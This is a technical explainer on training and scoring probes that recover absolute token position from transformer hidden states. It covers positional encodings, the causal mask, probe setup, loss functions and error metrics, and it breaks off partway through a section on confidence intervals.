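# Probing transformer hidden layers for absolute token position

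## How transformers receive information about token order

A transformer is the kind of neural network used in most large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) that it revises layer by layer. A position probe is a small, separate model trained to predict a token's position in the sequence from one of these vectors. Attention, the transformer's central operation, works the same way whatever order the tokens come in, so engineers have to supply the order by other means. Several of their methods never add a token's position to the vectors that a probe reads.

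### Tokens, layers and attention

A transformer first looks up each token in a table that gives every token in the vocabulary its own vector, called an embedding, so "dog" enters the model as the same numbers wherever it stands in the text. A stack of layers then transforms these vectors. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, with stacks of six layers and vectors of 512 numbers. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) was the first work to probe language models without any positional encoding. Its largest models have 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

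A hidden state is the vector that the transformer holds for one token after a given layer. A 1,024-token text passing through 24 layers produces 24,576 hidden states, and a position probe reads one at a time.

Each layer has two parts. One is a feed-forward network, which applies the same function to every token's vector separately and so cannot carry anything from one token to another. Attention does the carrying. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It scores token $i$ against token $j$ with a dot product,

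$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. It then exponentiates the scores for token $i$ and divides each by their sum (the softmax function), which yields positive weights $a_{ij}$ that add up to one. The output for token $i$ is the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$, and the model adds this to the vector it already had for that token. A layer runs several such computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices.

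The subscripts $i$ and $j$ in these formulas are only labels. No number in the computation depends on whether token $j$ comes before or after token $i$, or on how far apart they are.

### Three tokens in two orders

Suppose a single attention head processes "bites" in "dog bites man" and in "man bites dog", with one token per word. If the exponentiated scores of "bites" against "dog", "bites" and "man" are 2, 1 and 1, the attention weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. If the values of the three tokens are the single numbers 4, 8 and 12, the output is 2 + 2 + 3 = 7.

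The reversed sentence has the same three embeddings, so the queries, keys and values are also the same. The head now adds 3 + 2 + 2 and again gets 7. "Dog" and "man" also keep their earlier outputs, each in its new place. Adding layers does not change this, because the second layer receives the same three vectors in a different order.

Dufter, Schmitt and Schütze (2021), in *Position Information in Transformers*, give a short general proof that reordering a transformer's input token vectors reorders its outputs in the same way, a property called permutation equivariance. Let the rows of a matrix $X$ be the token vectors, and let $P$ be a matrix that reorders rows. Reordering the input turns the matrix of attention weights $A$ into $PAP^\top$ and the values $V$ into $PV$. Since $P^\top P$ is the identity, the output becomes $PAP^\top PV = PAV$, which is the original output reordered. Everything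 else in a layer works row by row, so the same holds for the whole network.

In such a network, therefore, the hidden state of "bites" depends on which tokens the sequence contains, not on their order. A probe could only guess the word's position from the word itself and the other tokens present. The lack of order information also severely hurts the model's own predictions. Haviv and colleagues trained a network of this kind to fill in blanked-out words, and its perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the predictions are, where lower is better) was 147, against about 4 for otherwise similar networks with a positional encoding.

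### Ways of supplying order

An encoding can convey absolute position, which is a token's index in the input sequence, or relative position, which is the distance between two tokens. Dufter and colleagues illustrate the difference by putting "Suddenly" in front of "the cat chased the dog". This changes the absolute position of every word in the original sentence but not the distance between "cat" and "dog".

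The oldest methods add a vector for each absolute position to the token's embedding before the first layer. Learned encodings, used in GPT-3, store these vectors in a table that is trained with the rest of the model. Their drawback is that positions beyond the end of the table have no vector. Sinusoidal encodings compute the vector from a formula, in which each pair of coordinates holds the sine and cosine of the position at one frequency. In the version Vaswani and colleagues used, the fastest pair repeats about every 6 tokens and the slowest about every 63,000, so the pairs together distinguish positions over a long range. They found almost no difference in performance between learned and sinusoidal vectors.

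Distance biases change the attention scores rather than the embeddings. In T5, presented in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2019), each head learns 32 numbers, one for each range of distances, and adds the appropriate one to the score. The ranges widen with distance, and all distances beyond 128 tokens share one number. ALiBi ("attention with linear biases"), presented in *Train Short, Test Long* (Press, Smith and Lewis, 2021), learns no biases. It multiplies the distance between two tokens by a slope fixed in advance for each head and subtracts the result from their attention score. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 down to 1/256, so the score for a token ten places back falls by 5 in the first head and by about 0.04 in the last.

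Rotary encoding, or RoPE, comes from Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, and it has since become the dominant choice in open-source language models. The model splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates, treats each pair as an arrow in the plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's absolute position. The research group EleutherAI explains the effect geometrically: a dot product depends on the lengths of two arrows and the angle between them, so moving both tokens 50 places along turns both arrows equally and leaves the product as it was. In symbols, with $R(\phi)$ for a rotation by the angle $\phi$, a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ give

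$$(R(m\theta)\,q)^\top (R(n\theta)\,k) = q^\top R((n-m)\theta)\,k.$$

In rotary position embedding, the dot product between a query at position $m$ and a key at position $n$ depends on position only through the offset $n-m$. Each pair of coordinates rotates by a different angle $\theta$ per position, for the same reason that the sinusoidal encoding uses many frequencies: fast rotations distinguish nearby positions, and slow rotations distinguish positions that are far apart.

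A transformer can also have no explicit positional encoding. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, call this design NoPE, while Haviv and colleagues had earlier called it NoPos. Language models of this kind work nearly as well as those with explicit encodings because of the causal mask.

| Encoding | Score of query $i$ against key $j$ (without scaling) | Does the method itself add position to the hidden state? |
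| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned or sinusoidal vectors | $q_i \cdot k_j$, computed from embedding plus position vector | Yes, before the first layer |
| T5 bias | $q_i \cdot k_j + b(j-i)$, with learned $b$ | No |
| ALiBi | $q_i \cdot k_j - m\,(i-j)$ for earlier tokens $j$, with fixed slope $m$ | No |
| RoPE | $q_i^\top R((j-i)\theta)\,k_j$, summed over coordinate pairs | No |
| NoPE | $q_i \cdot k_j$ | No |

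The right-hand column matters most for probing because a head's output is a weighted sum of values, so position vectors in the values can pass into the next hidden state. T5 biases, ALiBi and RoPE affect only the weights, and Press and colleagues concluded that the outputs of each layer then contain no explicit position information. With RoPE, a rotated query depends on its absolute position, as Li (2026) points out in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, but the model uses the rotated queries and keys only to compute scores, and the hidden state they come from stays unrotated.

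*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) observes that this division largely coincides with the one between absolute and relative encodings in modern models. Dufter and colleagues describe an exception, the Shortformer, which adds absolute position vectors to the queries and keys but not to the values.

### The causal mask

A language model that generates text predicts each token from the ones before it. In training it makes these predictions for all positions of a text at once, which would be pointless if attention could read the answer from later tokens. The causal mask prevents this by letting each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In practice, the model sets every attention score for a later token to minus infinity, so that token's weight is zero after exponentiation.

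The causal mask breaks the symmetry of the three-token example. In "dog bites man", "bites" can now attend only to "dog" and itself, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and its output is about 5.3. In "man bites dog", it attends to "man" and itself with weights of 1/2 each, and its output is 10. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), a mathematical walk-through of the transformer, accordingly limits its claim of permutation equivariance to attention without a causal mask.

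A single masked layer still can't distinguish some reorderings. In both "dog man bites" and "man dog bites", "bites" comes last, so it attends to all three tokens and gets the same value, 7. The difference appears in the second layer, because the first layer gives "dog" a different hidden state in each sequence. There, "dog" can attend only to itself in the first sequence but also to "man" in the second.

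A causally masked transformer can therefore be sensitive to token order without any positional encoding. Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the mask also lets the model estimate how many tokens precede the current one, which would amount to an absolute position. Order sensitivity alone does not establish that the hidden states contain this information.

### Probes, and what their success can mean

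Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave probes their name and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Training a probe must not change the model under study. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the general scheme, in which a model $f$ produces a representation $f_l(x)$ of the input $x$ at layer $l$, and a separate model $g$ learns to map this representation to some property $z$. In a position probe, the representation is the hidden state of one token and $z$ is that token's absolute position.

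A linear probe applies one linear map to the hidden state to output either a number or a score for each possible position. An MLP probe has at least one hidden layer and a nonlinearity, so it can compute more complicated functions of the hidden state.

In a model with learned or sinusoidal position vectors, a probe on the early layers is expected to succeed, because the position vector is one of the terms summed to form the first layer's input. Absolute position can also be detected in models that use RoPE or NoPE, where it must come from something other than the encoding. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) explain that, given RoPE's design, if the same word occurs 50 tokens into a text and again 100 tokens in, a model should be able to tell the two occurrences apart only by the surrounding tokens. Yet they find traces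 of absolute position in the attention patterns of RoPE models. For NoPE, *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports that probes recover absolute position from hidden states, at least up to the length of the longest sequence seen in training.

Even where a probe succeeds, three different claims are in play, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

The weakest claim is that position is decodable, meaning that some probe predicts it from the hidden state better than a guess that ignores the hidden state. Low error on text not used to train the probe supports this claim directly. High error is harder to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that the information may be absent or the probe may be too weak to extract it.

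A stronger claim is that the model represents position in a simple form, for instance as a quantity that grows steadily along one direction in the space of hidden states. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between having information and having it in a convenient form by comparing a photograph of a lion with a printout of the file's raw bytes. Both contain the same information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the danger quickly. Similarly, suppose a hidden state represented position as a clock hand that makes one full turn over the sequence. The tip of the hand would determine the position exactly, but no linear map from its two coordinates to a single number could recover it, whereas a small nonlinear network could come close. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) therefore distinguishes between whether information is present, whether it is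 linearly decodable, and how complex a decoder must be to extract it. A low error from an MLP probe doesn't establish that the model represents position in a simple form.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the position, meaning that its predictions would change if the position signal in the hidden state changed. A probe score alone cannot establish this. Belinkov explains that researchers train the probe separately from the model, and the probe's training does not take into account what the model does with the representation. He describes an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict it from the model's representations. Researchers now take this limit into account. For example, *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) treats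 probe accuracy only as a measure of decodability and makes no causal claims from it.

A probe may detect absolute position even if the model does not use it, which is a particular concern for models whose encoding does not supply absolute position. The causal mask makes the set of tokens each token can attend to depend on its position, whether or not this helps predict the next word. A trace of position could therefore be a by-product of the architecture that a probe can read but every later layer ignores. Testing whether the model uses this trace requires altering it and observing the effect on the model's output.

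## Training a position probe, step by step

Position is unusually convenient to probe for because every token's index serves as its label, whereas many probing studies need people to label their data. The procedure is short, but several steps can go wrong unnoticed and make the final error misleadingly low or high.

### From text to a score

The first step is to freeze the language model so that training adjusts only the probe's weights. If training also adjusted the model, the model would learn to store position because that lowers the probe's error, and a good score would describe the altered model rather than the original. Haviv and colleagues rely on this step for the validity of their findings.

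The frozen model then processes text that was not in its training data. It may have memorised passages from that data, and the words of a memorised passage can reveal how far along a token is. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* by feeding random vectors instead of text to an untrained model. The sequences should also have equal lengths. If many are short, low positions outnumber high ones, and a probe can reduce its average error by guessing low.

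Next, the researcher stores the hidden state of each token at each layer. For a model with 24 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, a single 1,024-token sequence takes about 100 megabytes at two bytes per number. Keeping only some of the tokens saves space. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, for example, fits its probes to every sixteenth token. Papers also number layers differently. In that paper, "layer 0" means the output of the first layer, while in *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) it means the embeddings, before any attention, so results with the same layer number are one layer apart.

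Each stored vector is labelled with its token's index. The data should then be split into training and test sets by document. Neighbouring tokens in a causal transformer share almost all of their context, and Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, found that neighbouring tokens tend to have more similar vectors than distant ones. If a random split of tokens puts token 500 of a document in the training set and token 501 in the test set, a flexible probe can match the second vector to the first and answer 500. The probe is then off by only one token without having learned anything that would help with a new document.

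Work on other properties suggests how large such a leak can be. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained probes to detect hallucinations on a dataset with several questions about each scientist. On a Llama model, one probe, a small neural network, scored 0.765 when all questions about a scientist stayed on the same side of the split, and 0.904 when the questions were split at random (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Another method gained only 0.009 from the random split, so the effect depends heavily on the probe. A leak can even lower the score. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a random split separated near-identical examples that had opposite labels, and accuracy at one layer was 0.244, against 0.56 with a proper split. In position probing, neighbouring tokens have nearly equal labels, so a leak should inflate the probe's score.

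Before fitting, the researcher standardises the features by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This matters because the coordinates of a hidden state can differ greatly in scale. In the last layer of XLNet, an older language model, Timkey and van Schijndel found one coordinate that averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. Without standardisation, a few such coordinates can dominate the early stages of training, and any penalty on large weights falls unevenly on the rest. Deleting these coordinates would be a poor remedy, because Timkey and van Schijndel also found that they correlate strongly with absolute position. The means and standard deviations should come only from the training documents, so that the test documents remain new to the whole procedure.

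Each layer then gets its own probe, because two layers may encode position equally clearly but along different directions. With a shared probe, the change of direction would look like a loss of information.

Finally, the researcher scores each probe on the test documents, because a probe with many parameters could reach a low training error largely by memorising. For the probes that it later applies to longer texts, for example, *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* samples 504 positions from each of 64 sequences, or 32,256 vectors per layer, and fits a network with about twice that many parameters. A researcher who also uses scores to choose a layer or a penalty strength needs a third set of documents for that choice, or the reported score will be too good.

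In outline, with sequences of N tokens and position scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

```
freeze(model)
train_docs, test_docs = split_by_document(unseen_docs)

function collect(docs, layer):
    X, y = [], []
    for doc in docs:
        states = hidden_states(model, doc, layer)
        for p from 1 to N-1:              # leaves out the first token
            add states[p] to X
            add p / (N-1) to y
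    return X, y

for each layer:
    X, y = collect(train_docs, layer)
    m, s = mean(X), standard_deviation(X)
    probe = fit((X - m) / s, y)
    X_test, y_test = collect(test_docs, layer)
    guess = probe((X_test - m) / s)
    error[layer] = mean(|guess - y_test|) * (N-1)    # in tokens
```

### The first token and packed documents

The pseudocode leaves out position 0, which is a choice that needs some explanation. It also assumes that each sequence holds one document.

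Many language models are trained with a special start token at the beginning of every input. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) trained small models with this token always first and found that omitting it afterwards raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. Hidden states from a model run this way are a poor guide to its normal operation, so the probing run should include the start token if training did, but only once. Some software inserts the token at two separate stages, and *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* describes a probe on a Mistral model that performed at chance with this error. Correcting it changed both the selected layer and the score. For a position probe, a second start token also shifts every label by one, though that is probably the smaller problem.

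Under the causal mask, the token at position 0 can attend only to itself, so, as Ruscio and colleagues point out, its hidden state is the same for every input that begins with the start token. A probe will get this position right by recognising one fixed vector. This hardly changes an average over 1,024 positions, but the vector can affect the standardisation. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, examined seven Llama and Qwen models and found that over 98% of vocabulary items develop extreme values in a few coordinates of the middle layers when they come first.

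For example, if a coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 for ordinary tokens but equals 1,000 for the first token of each 512-token sequence, its standard deviation over all tokens is about 44. Standardising then shrinks the ordinary values by a factor of 44, making any position signal in them hard for a penalised or briefly trained probe to pick up. Leaving out the first token avoids this. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* uses only positions from 128 upwards.

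Packing is also a problem because it can give a token two positions. Developers usually join training documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length. If a document begins at index 600 of such a sequence, its tenth token has index 609 in the sequence but index 9 in the document.

The attention mask determines which of these a hidden state can reflect. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 packs documents without a mask between them, so a token can attend to earlier documents in the same sequence. Llama 3 used a mask that limits each token's attention to its own document. With such a mask, a NoPE or RoPE model computes the same hidden state for the tenth token wherever its document begins, and no probe could recover the 609. A researcher who used sequence indices as labels would wrongly conclude that the model had lost position information.

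For learned or sinusoidal position vectors, it also matters whether the numbering restarts with each document. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that restarts it. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (2024) masks attention between documents but numbers positions across the whole sequence. Its model uses RoPE, in which position affects attention scores only through the distance between tokens, so restarting would have made no difference within a document.

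Probing with one long document per sequence avoids these complications. If documents are too short, researchers can join them. In *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026) joined Wikipedia text into 512-token sequences. When documents are joined, the labels must match the model's attention mask and position numbering, and no document should appear on both sides of the data split.

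### Targets and their losses

The most literal target is one class per position. Haviv and colleagues used 1,024 classes, numbered 0 to 1,023. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, $-\log \hat{p}_y$, where $\hat{p}_y$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct position $y$. This loss ignores distance. If the true position is 500, the loss is the same whether the probe puts all the remaining probability on 501 or on 900. The probe therefore has to learn from examples that neighbouring classes resemble each other, which takes a lot of data. Haviv and colleagues trained on 640 million hidden states per layer, counting any repeats, or 625,000 for each position. The advantage of a classifier is that it doesn't require position to vary smoothly, let alone along a single direction.

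The alternative is to predict a number, usually the index divided by the highest index. Without this scaling, targets could run into the thousands, and each sequence length would need its own learning rate and penalty. The simplest loss is the squared error, $(\hat{y}-y)^2$. Ridge regression, which Lequeu and colleagues used, adds a penalty on the squared size of the weights and has an exact solution, so there is no learning rate or number of steps to choose. The weakness of squared error is that it weights large errors heavily, since doubling an error quadruples the loss.

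SmoothL1 is a compromise between squared and absolute error. As the documentation of PyTorch's *SmoothL1Loss* defines it, an error $e=\hat{y}-y$ costs

$$
\ell(e)=\begin{cases} e^2/(2\beta) & \text{if } |e|<\beta,\\ |e|-\beta/2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* sets $\beta$ to 0.01 and divides positions by 8,191, so the loss switches from squared to absolute error at about 82 tokens. Doubling an error of 1,000 tokens therefore only about doubles the loss.

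The choice of loss matters most when a hidden state leaves the position uncertain. Suppose that a certain kind of hidden state occurs at position 100 in 60% of cases and at position 900 in the other 40%. Predicting 420 minimizes squared error, although 420 is never the correct position. Predicting 100 minimizes absolute error, and a value close to 100 minimizes SmoothL1. A classifier that outputs its most probable class also predicts 100. The mean absolute error is 384 tokens for a prediction of 420 and 320 for a prediction of 100. A probe trained with squared error can therefore have a higher mean absolute error than the others, even if they all extract the same information.

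Probes can also be trained on coarser targets than the exact index. Lequeu and colleagues predicted the index, the number of the segment a token belongs to, and the token's progress through that segment. A new segment starts after closing punctuation or a line break. Progress runs from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last, so the sixth token of an eleven-token segment has the value 0.5. The segment number rises with the index, so a probe can do well on it by estimating absolute position alone. Progress is a different property from absolute position because it restarts at 0 in each segment. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) used prompts that list 20 objects in boxes and predicted each box's place in the list, a task with 20 classes and a chance accuracy of 5%. The prompts assigned objects to places at random, so a probe could not infer an object's place from its identity.

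### Settings and sizes in five studies

The five studies below all train probes for absolute position, but they differ in nearly every setting. ReLU and GELU are nonlinear functions applied between a network's layers, and Adam and AdamW are standard gradient descent methods.

| Study | Input sequences | Target | Probe | Fitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haviv and colleagues | Text, 1,024 tokens | 1,024 classes | Two-layer ReLU network, width not reported | Adam, peak learning rate 0.002, 10,000 steps of 64,000 tokens |
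| Chi and colleagues | Random vectors, length 512 | One class per position | Two-layer ReLU network | Adam, learning rate 0.001, 5,000 updates, batches of 32 |
| Zuo and colleagues | Random digits, length 32 | Position, loss not reported | Four-layer ReLU network | 1,600 training and 1,600 test samples |
| Lequeu and colleagues | Joined Wikipedia text, 512 tokens | Index divided by 512 | Linear, ridge regression | 400 training and 100 test documents, five runs |
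| *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* | Text, 8,192 tokens | Index divided by 8,191 | Two-layer GELU network, width 64 | AdamW, learning rate 0.0003, SmoothL1 |

Zuo and colleagues used the strictest split. They trained their probes on sequences of the digits 5 to 9 and tested them only on the digits 0 to 4, so the probes could not score well by memorizing which vectors belonged to which tokens.

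The target affects a probe's size more than the number of layers does. A linear classifier from 2,048 dimensions to 1,024 positions, which would suit the largest models of Haviv and colleagues, has 2,048 × 1,024 = 2,097,152 weights, plus 1,024 constants. The ridge regression of Lequeu and colleagues maps 720 dimensions to one number, so it has 720 weights and one constant. A linear classifier for the same vectors and 512 positions would have 512 times as many parameters.

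A nonlinear probe can be much smaller than a linear one. The network in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* takes in 1,024 dimensions, has 64 hidden units and outputs one number, which gives

$$
1{,}024\times 64 + 64 + 64 + 1 = 65{,}665
$$

parameters, about 3% of the size of the linear classifier with 1,024 outputs. For the two-layer classifier of Haviv and colleagues, a hidden width of $h$ would mean $3{,}073h + 1{,}024$ parameters. That is about 200,000 for a width of 64 and 6.3 million for a width of 2,048, so without the width the size of their probe remains unknown.

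## Measuring the error between predicted and true position

Three of these five studies score their probes by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance in tokens between the predicted and the true position. For $n$ test tokens with true positions $y_i$ and predictions $\hat{y}_i$,

$$
\mathrm{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{y}_i - y_i|.
$$

Suppose a probe makes these five predictions:

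| True position | 10 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 900 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted position | 12 | 195 | 430 | 600 | 837 |
| Absolute error | 2 | 5 | 30 | 0 | 63 |

The absolute errors add up to 100, so the MAE is 20 tokens. Without the absolute values, the errors from guesses that are too high and too low would partly cancel, and the average would be −7.2 tokens.

A mean absolute error (MAE) of 20 tokens would be excellent for sequences of 8,192 tokens but worthless for sequences of 64, where always predicting position 32 gives an MAE of 16.

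### Baselines

The constant predictor ignores the hidden state and always predicts the middle position. If every position in a sequence of length $L$ occurs equally often, the distances from the middle range evenly from 0 to $L/2$, so they average $L/4$. This gives an MAE of 128 tokens for a length of 512 and 256 tokens for a length of 1,024. Chi and colleagues give the 128-token figure as the baseline for their probes. No other constant gives a lower MAE, and always predicting 0 gives about $L/2$.

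Guessing a position uniformly at random gives a larger average error than always guessing the middle. For a token a fraction $t$ of the way through a sequence of length $L$, the guess falls before the token with probability $t$, at an average distance of $tL/2$, and after it with probability $1-t$, at an average distance of $(1-t)L/2$. The expected error is therefore $L\,(t^2+(1-t)^2)/2$, which is $L/4$ for a token in the middle and $L/2$ for one at either end. Averaged over all tokens, it is $L/3$, or 341 tokens for a length of 1,024.

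The choice of baseline affects how good a probe's error looks. Haviv and colleagues compare their probes with a random baseline. Over 1,024 positions, an MAE of 300 would be modestly better than uniform guessing, which gives about 341, but worse than always predicting the middle position, which gives 256.

The baseline also depends on which positions the test includes. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* gives the constant predictor an MAE of 2,016 tokens. This is less than 2,048, a quarter of the 8,192-token sequence length, because the test leaves out the first 128 tokens. Positions 128 to 8,191 span 8,064 tokens, and a quarter of that is 2,016. Keeping only every sixteenth position does not change the MAE, because the 504 remaining positions have the same average distance from their middle.

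### Other measures, and how to convert between them

Papers report the error in several other ways. The last column of this table gives the constant predictor's score when positions are evenly spread over $L$.

| Measure | Definition | Perfect probe | Constant predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decodability | 100 × (1 − MAE / MAE of the constant predictor) | 100% | 0% |
| Root mean squared error (RMSE) | Square root of the average squared error | 0 | About 0.29 $L$ |
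| Normalised RMSE | RMSE divided by $L$ | 0 | About 0.29 |
| $R^2$ | 1 − average squared error / variance of the true positions | 1 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely predictions follow a rising straight line when plotted against true positions | 1 | Undefined |
| Exact accuracy | Share of tokens whose predicted position is exactly right | 100% | 1/$L$ |

Decodability makes errors comparable across sequence lengths. An MAE of 100 tokens corresponds to a decodability of 22% over 512 positions and 95% over 8,192. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* also averages decodability over 16 layers, which hides differences between them. Its highest score, about 47%, corresponds to an average error of roughly 1,060 tokens. That score could come from 16 similar layers, or from eight layers at 90% and eight at 5%.

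Lequeu and colleagues report $R^2$, the share of the variance in position that the predictions account for. Evenly spread positions have a standard deviation of $L/\sqrt{12}$, which is about 148 tokens for a length of 512, so

$$
\mathrm{RMSE} = \frac{L}{\sqrt{12}}\sqrt{1-R^2}.
$$

For their model with learned position vectors, the probes on the first two layers reached an $R^2$ of 0.99, or an RMSE of about 15 tokens. The best layer of their RoPE model reached 0.32, or about 122 tokens. An $R^2$ of 0.32 lowers the RMSE by only 18% compared with always predicting the mean position, and halving it would take an $R^2$ of 0.75.

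Converting $R^2$ to MAE requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the MAE is about 80% of the RMSE. The two scores then correspond to MAEs of roughly 12 and 97 tokens, or decodabilities of 91% and 24%. Whatever the distribution, the MAE cannot exceed the RMSE.

$R^2$ also rises with the range of positions. An RMSE of 122 tokens gives an $R^2$ of 0.32 over 512 positions but 0.83 over 1,024, although the predictions are no more precise.

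Zuo and colleagues divide the RMSE by the input length (NRMSE). Scores on this scale can look small because even the constant predictor gets 0.29. On their 32-token sequences, a score of 0.2 would mean an RMSE of 6.4 tokens, only 31% below that baseline. The corresponding $R^2$ is $1 - 12 \times \mathrm{NRMSE}^2$, or 0.52 in this case. All the squared measures are sensitive to a few large errors. In the five-token example, the RMSE is 31 tokens, and the one error of 63 tokens accounts for 81% of the total squared error.

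Zuo and colleagues also report correlation, which does not measure errors of scale or offset. If a probe always answers half the true position, its correlation is 1, but over 1,024 positions its MAE is 256 tokens, the same as the constant predictor's, and its $R^2$ is also about 0. The correlation is still informative here because it shows that the error can be corrected, in this case by doubling every answer.

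Exact accuracy has the opposite fault of counting near misses as complete failures. A probe that is always one token off scores 0%, while one that is right half the time and otherwise guesses at random scores 50%, despite an MAE of about 171 tokens. It is better suited to a small set of distinct places, such as the 20 list positions in *Shifting Mechanisms*.

### Error at each position

Every measure so far compresses the whole sequence into one number. Consider a probe that is exact on the first 100 of 1,024 positions and gives the same answer, the middle of the remaining range, for all the others. Its average error on those 924 positions is 924/4 = 231 tokens, so its overall MAE is

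$$
\frac{100 \times 0 + 924 \times 231}{1{,}024} \approx 208 \text{ tokens}.
$$

The constant predictor has an error of 256, so this error corresponds to a decodability of 19%. The probe cannot tell any two positions apart in the last 90% of the sequence, though the 19% could be misread as a weak position signal throughout.

The same thing can happen with $R^2$. Over 512 positions, a probe that predicts the first 62 positions exactly and a constant afterwards has an $R^2$ of 0.32, which is also the score of the best RoPE layer in Lequeu and colleagues. Their score alone therefore does not show whether the signal extends over the whole text.

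The remedy is to plot the error against the true position, averaging over test documents and, if the curve is too noisy, over small groups of neighbouring positions. Low error in the middle of the range can be misleading. When hidden states carry little information about position, a probe trained to minimise its error will predict positions near the middle, so its error will be low there even though it can barely tell positions apart. The probe in the first example has almost no error around position 560 because it predicts that position for every input.

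A second plot, of predicted against true position, shows this. The line is diagonal if the probe is exact and flat if it is uninformative. In Haviv and colleagues' version of this plot, the predictions become less precise later in the sequence. It helps to show the spread of individual predictions as well as their mean, because widely scattered predictions can still have a mean close to the diagonal.

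### Turning a classifier's output into one position

A classifier gives a probability for every position, but computing an MAE requires a single predicted position. The obvious choice is the most probable one. Two alternatives are the mean, which weights each position by its probability, and the median, which has half the probability on either side. According to *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024), the most probable answer maximises exact accuracy, the mean minimises expected squared error, and the median minimises expected absolute error.

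The median minimizes the expected absolute error. Moving the prediction one token to the right reduces the distance to every position further right by one and increases the distance to all the others by one. The move therefore lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies further right, which stops being true at the median.

In the earlier example of a hidden state that occurs at position 100 or 900, the most probable position and the median were the same. They come apart if a classifier still puts 40% of its probability on position 900 but spreads the other 60% evenly over positions 100 to 199. If these probabilities are correct, the rules perform as follows:

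| Rule | Answer | Chance of being exactly right | Expected absolute error | Root of expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable position | 900 | 40% | 450 | 582 |
| Mean | 450 | 0% | 360 | 368 |
| Median | 183 | 0.6% | 309 | 455 |

Each rule performs best on the score it is designed for. Always answering 512 would give an expected absolute error of 373, which is lower than the error from choosing the most probable position. A classifier can therefore extract information about position and still have a higher MAE than the constant predictor. Haviv and colleagues do not state which rule they used. If they took the most probable class, the median might have given lower errors from the same probes.

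The choice of rule matters less when the probabilities are concentrated around one answer. Lukasik and colleagues had language models predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews and compared the models' default answers with the median of 16 sampled answers. The median lowered the MAE from 0.495 to 0.474 stars for the smallest model but only from 0.294 to 0.291 for the largest. For position probes, the rule should therefore matter most in layers with a weak position signal.

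The median's accuracy also depends on the accuracy of the predicted probabilities. *TRACT* (2025), a paper on using language models to grade text, notes that a model trained with cross-entropy can have a high numerical error even with the best rule for turning probabilities into a prediction, because its training loss does not match the metric used to score it.

A probe that has information about position can still look worse than one that always outputs the same number if it is trained on squared error but scored by MAE. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One forecaster reported the true expected value each day, and another always answered 0.05. The constant forecaster had the lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. When the informed forecaster reported the median instead of the mean, its MAE fell to 0.86. Ridge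 regression estimates a mean, so squared measures such as $R^2$ test a ridge probe more fairly. MAE suits a probe trained on absolute error or a similar loss.

### Confidence intervals

Test sets for position probes contain far fewer independent observations than tokens. The 100 test documents of Lequeu and colleagues, at 512 tokens each, contain 51,200 tokens, but errors within a document are likely to be related. If something about a document makes the probe guess too high at one token, it will probably guess too high at the next.

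Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, describes the standard correction for grouped data. With $B$ observations in each group, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor of about

$$
1 + \rho\,(B-1),
$$

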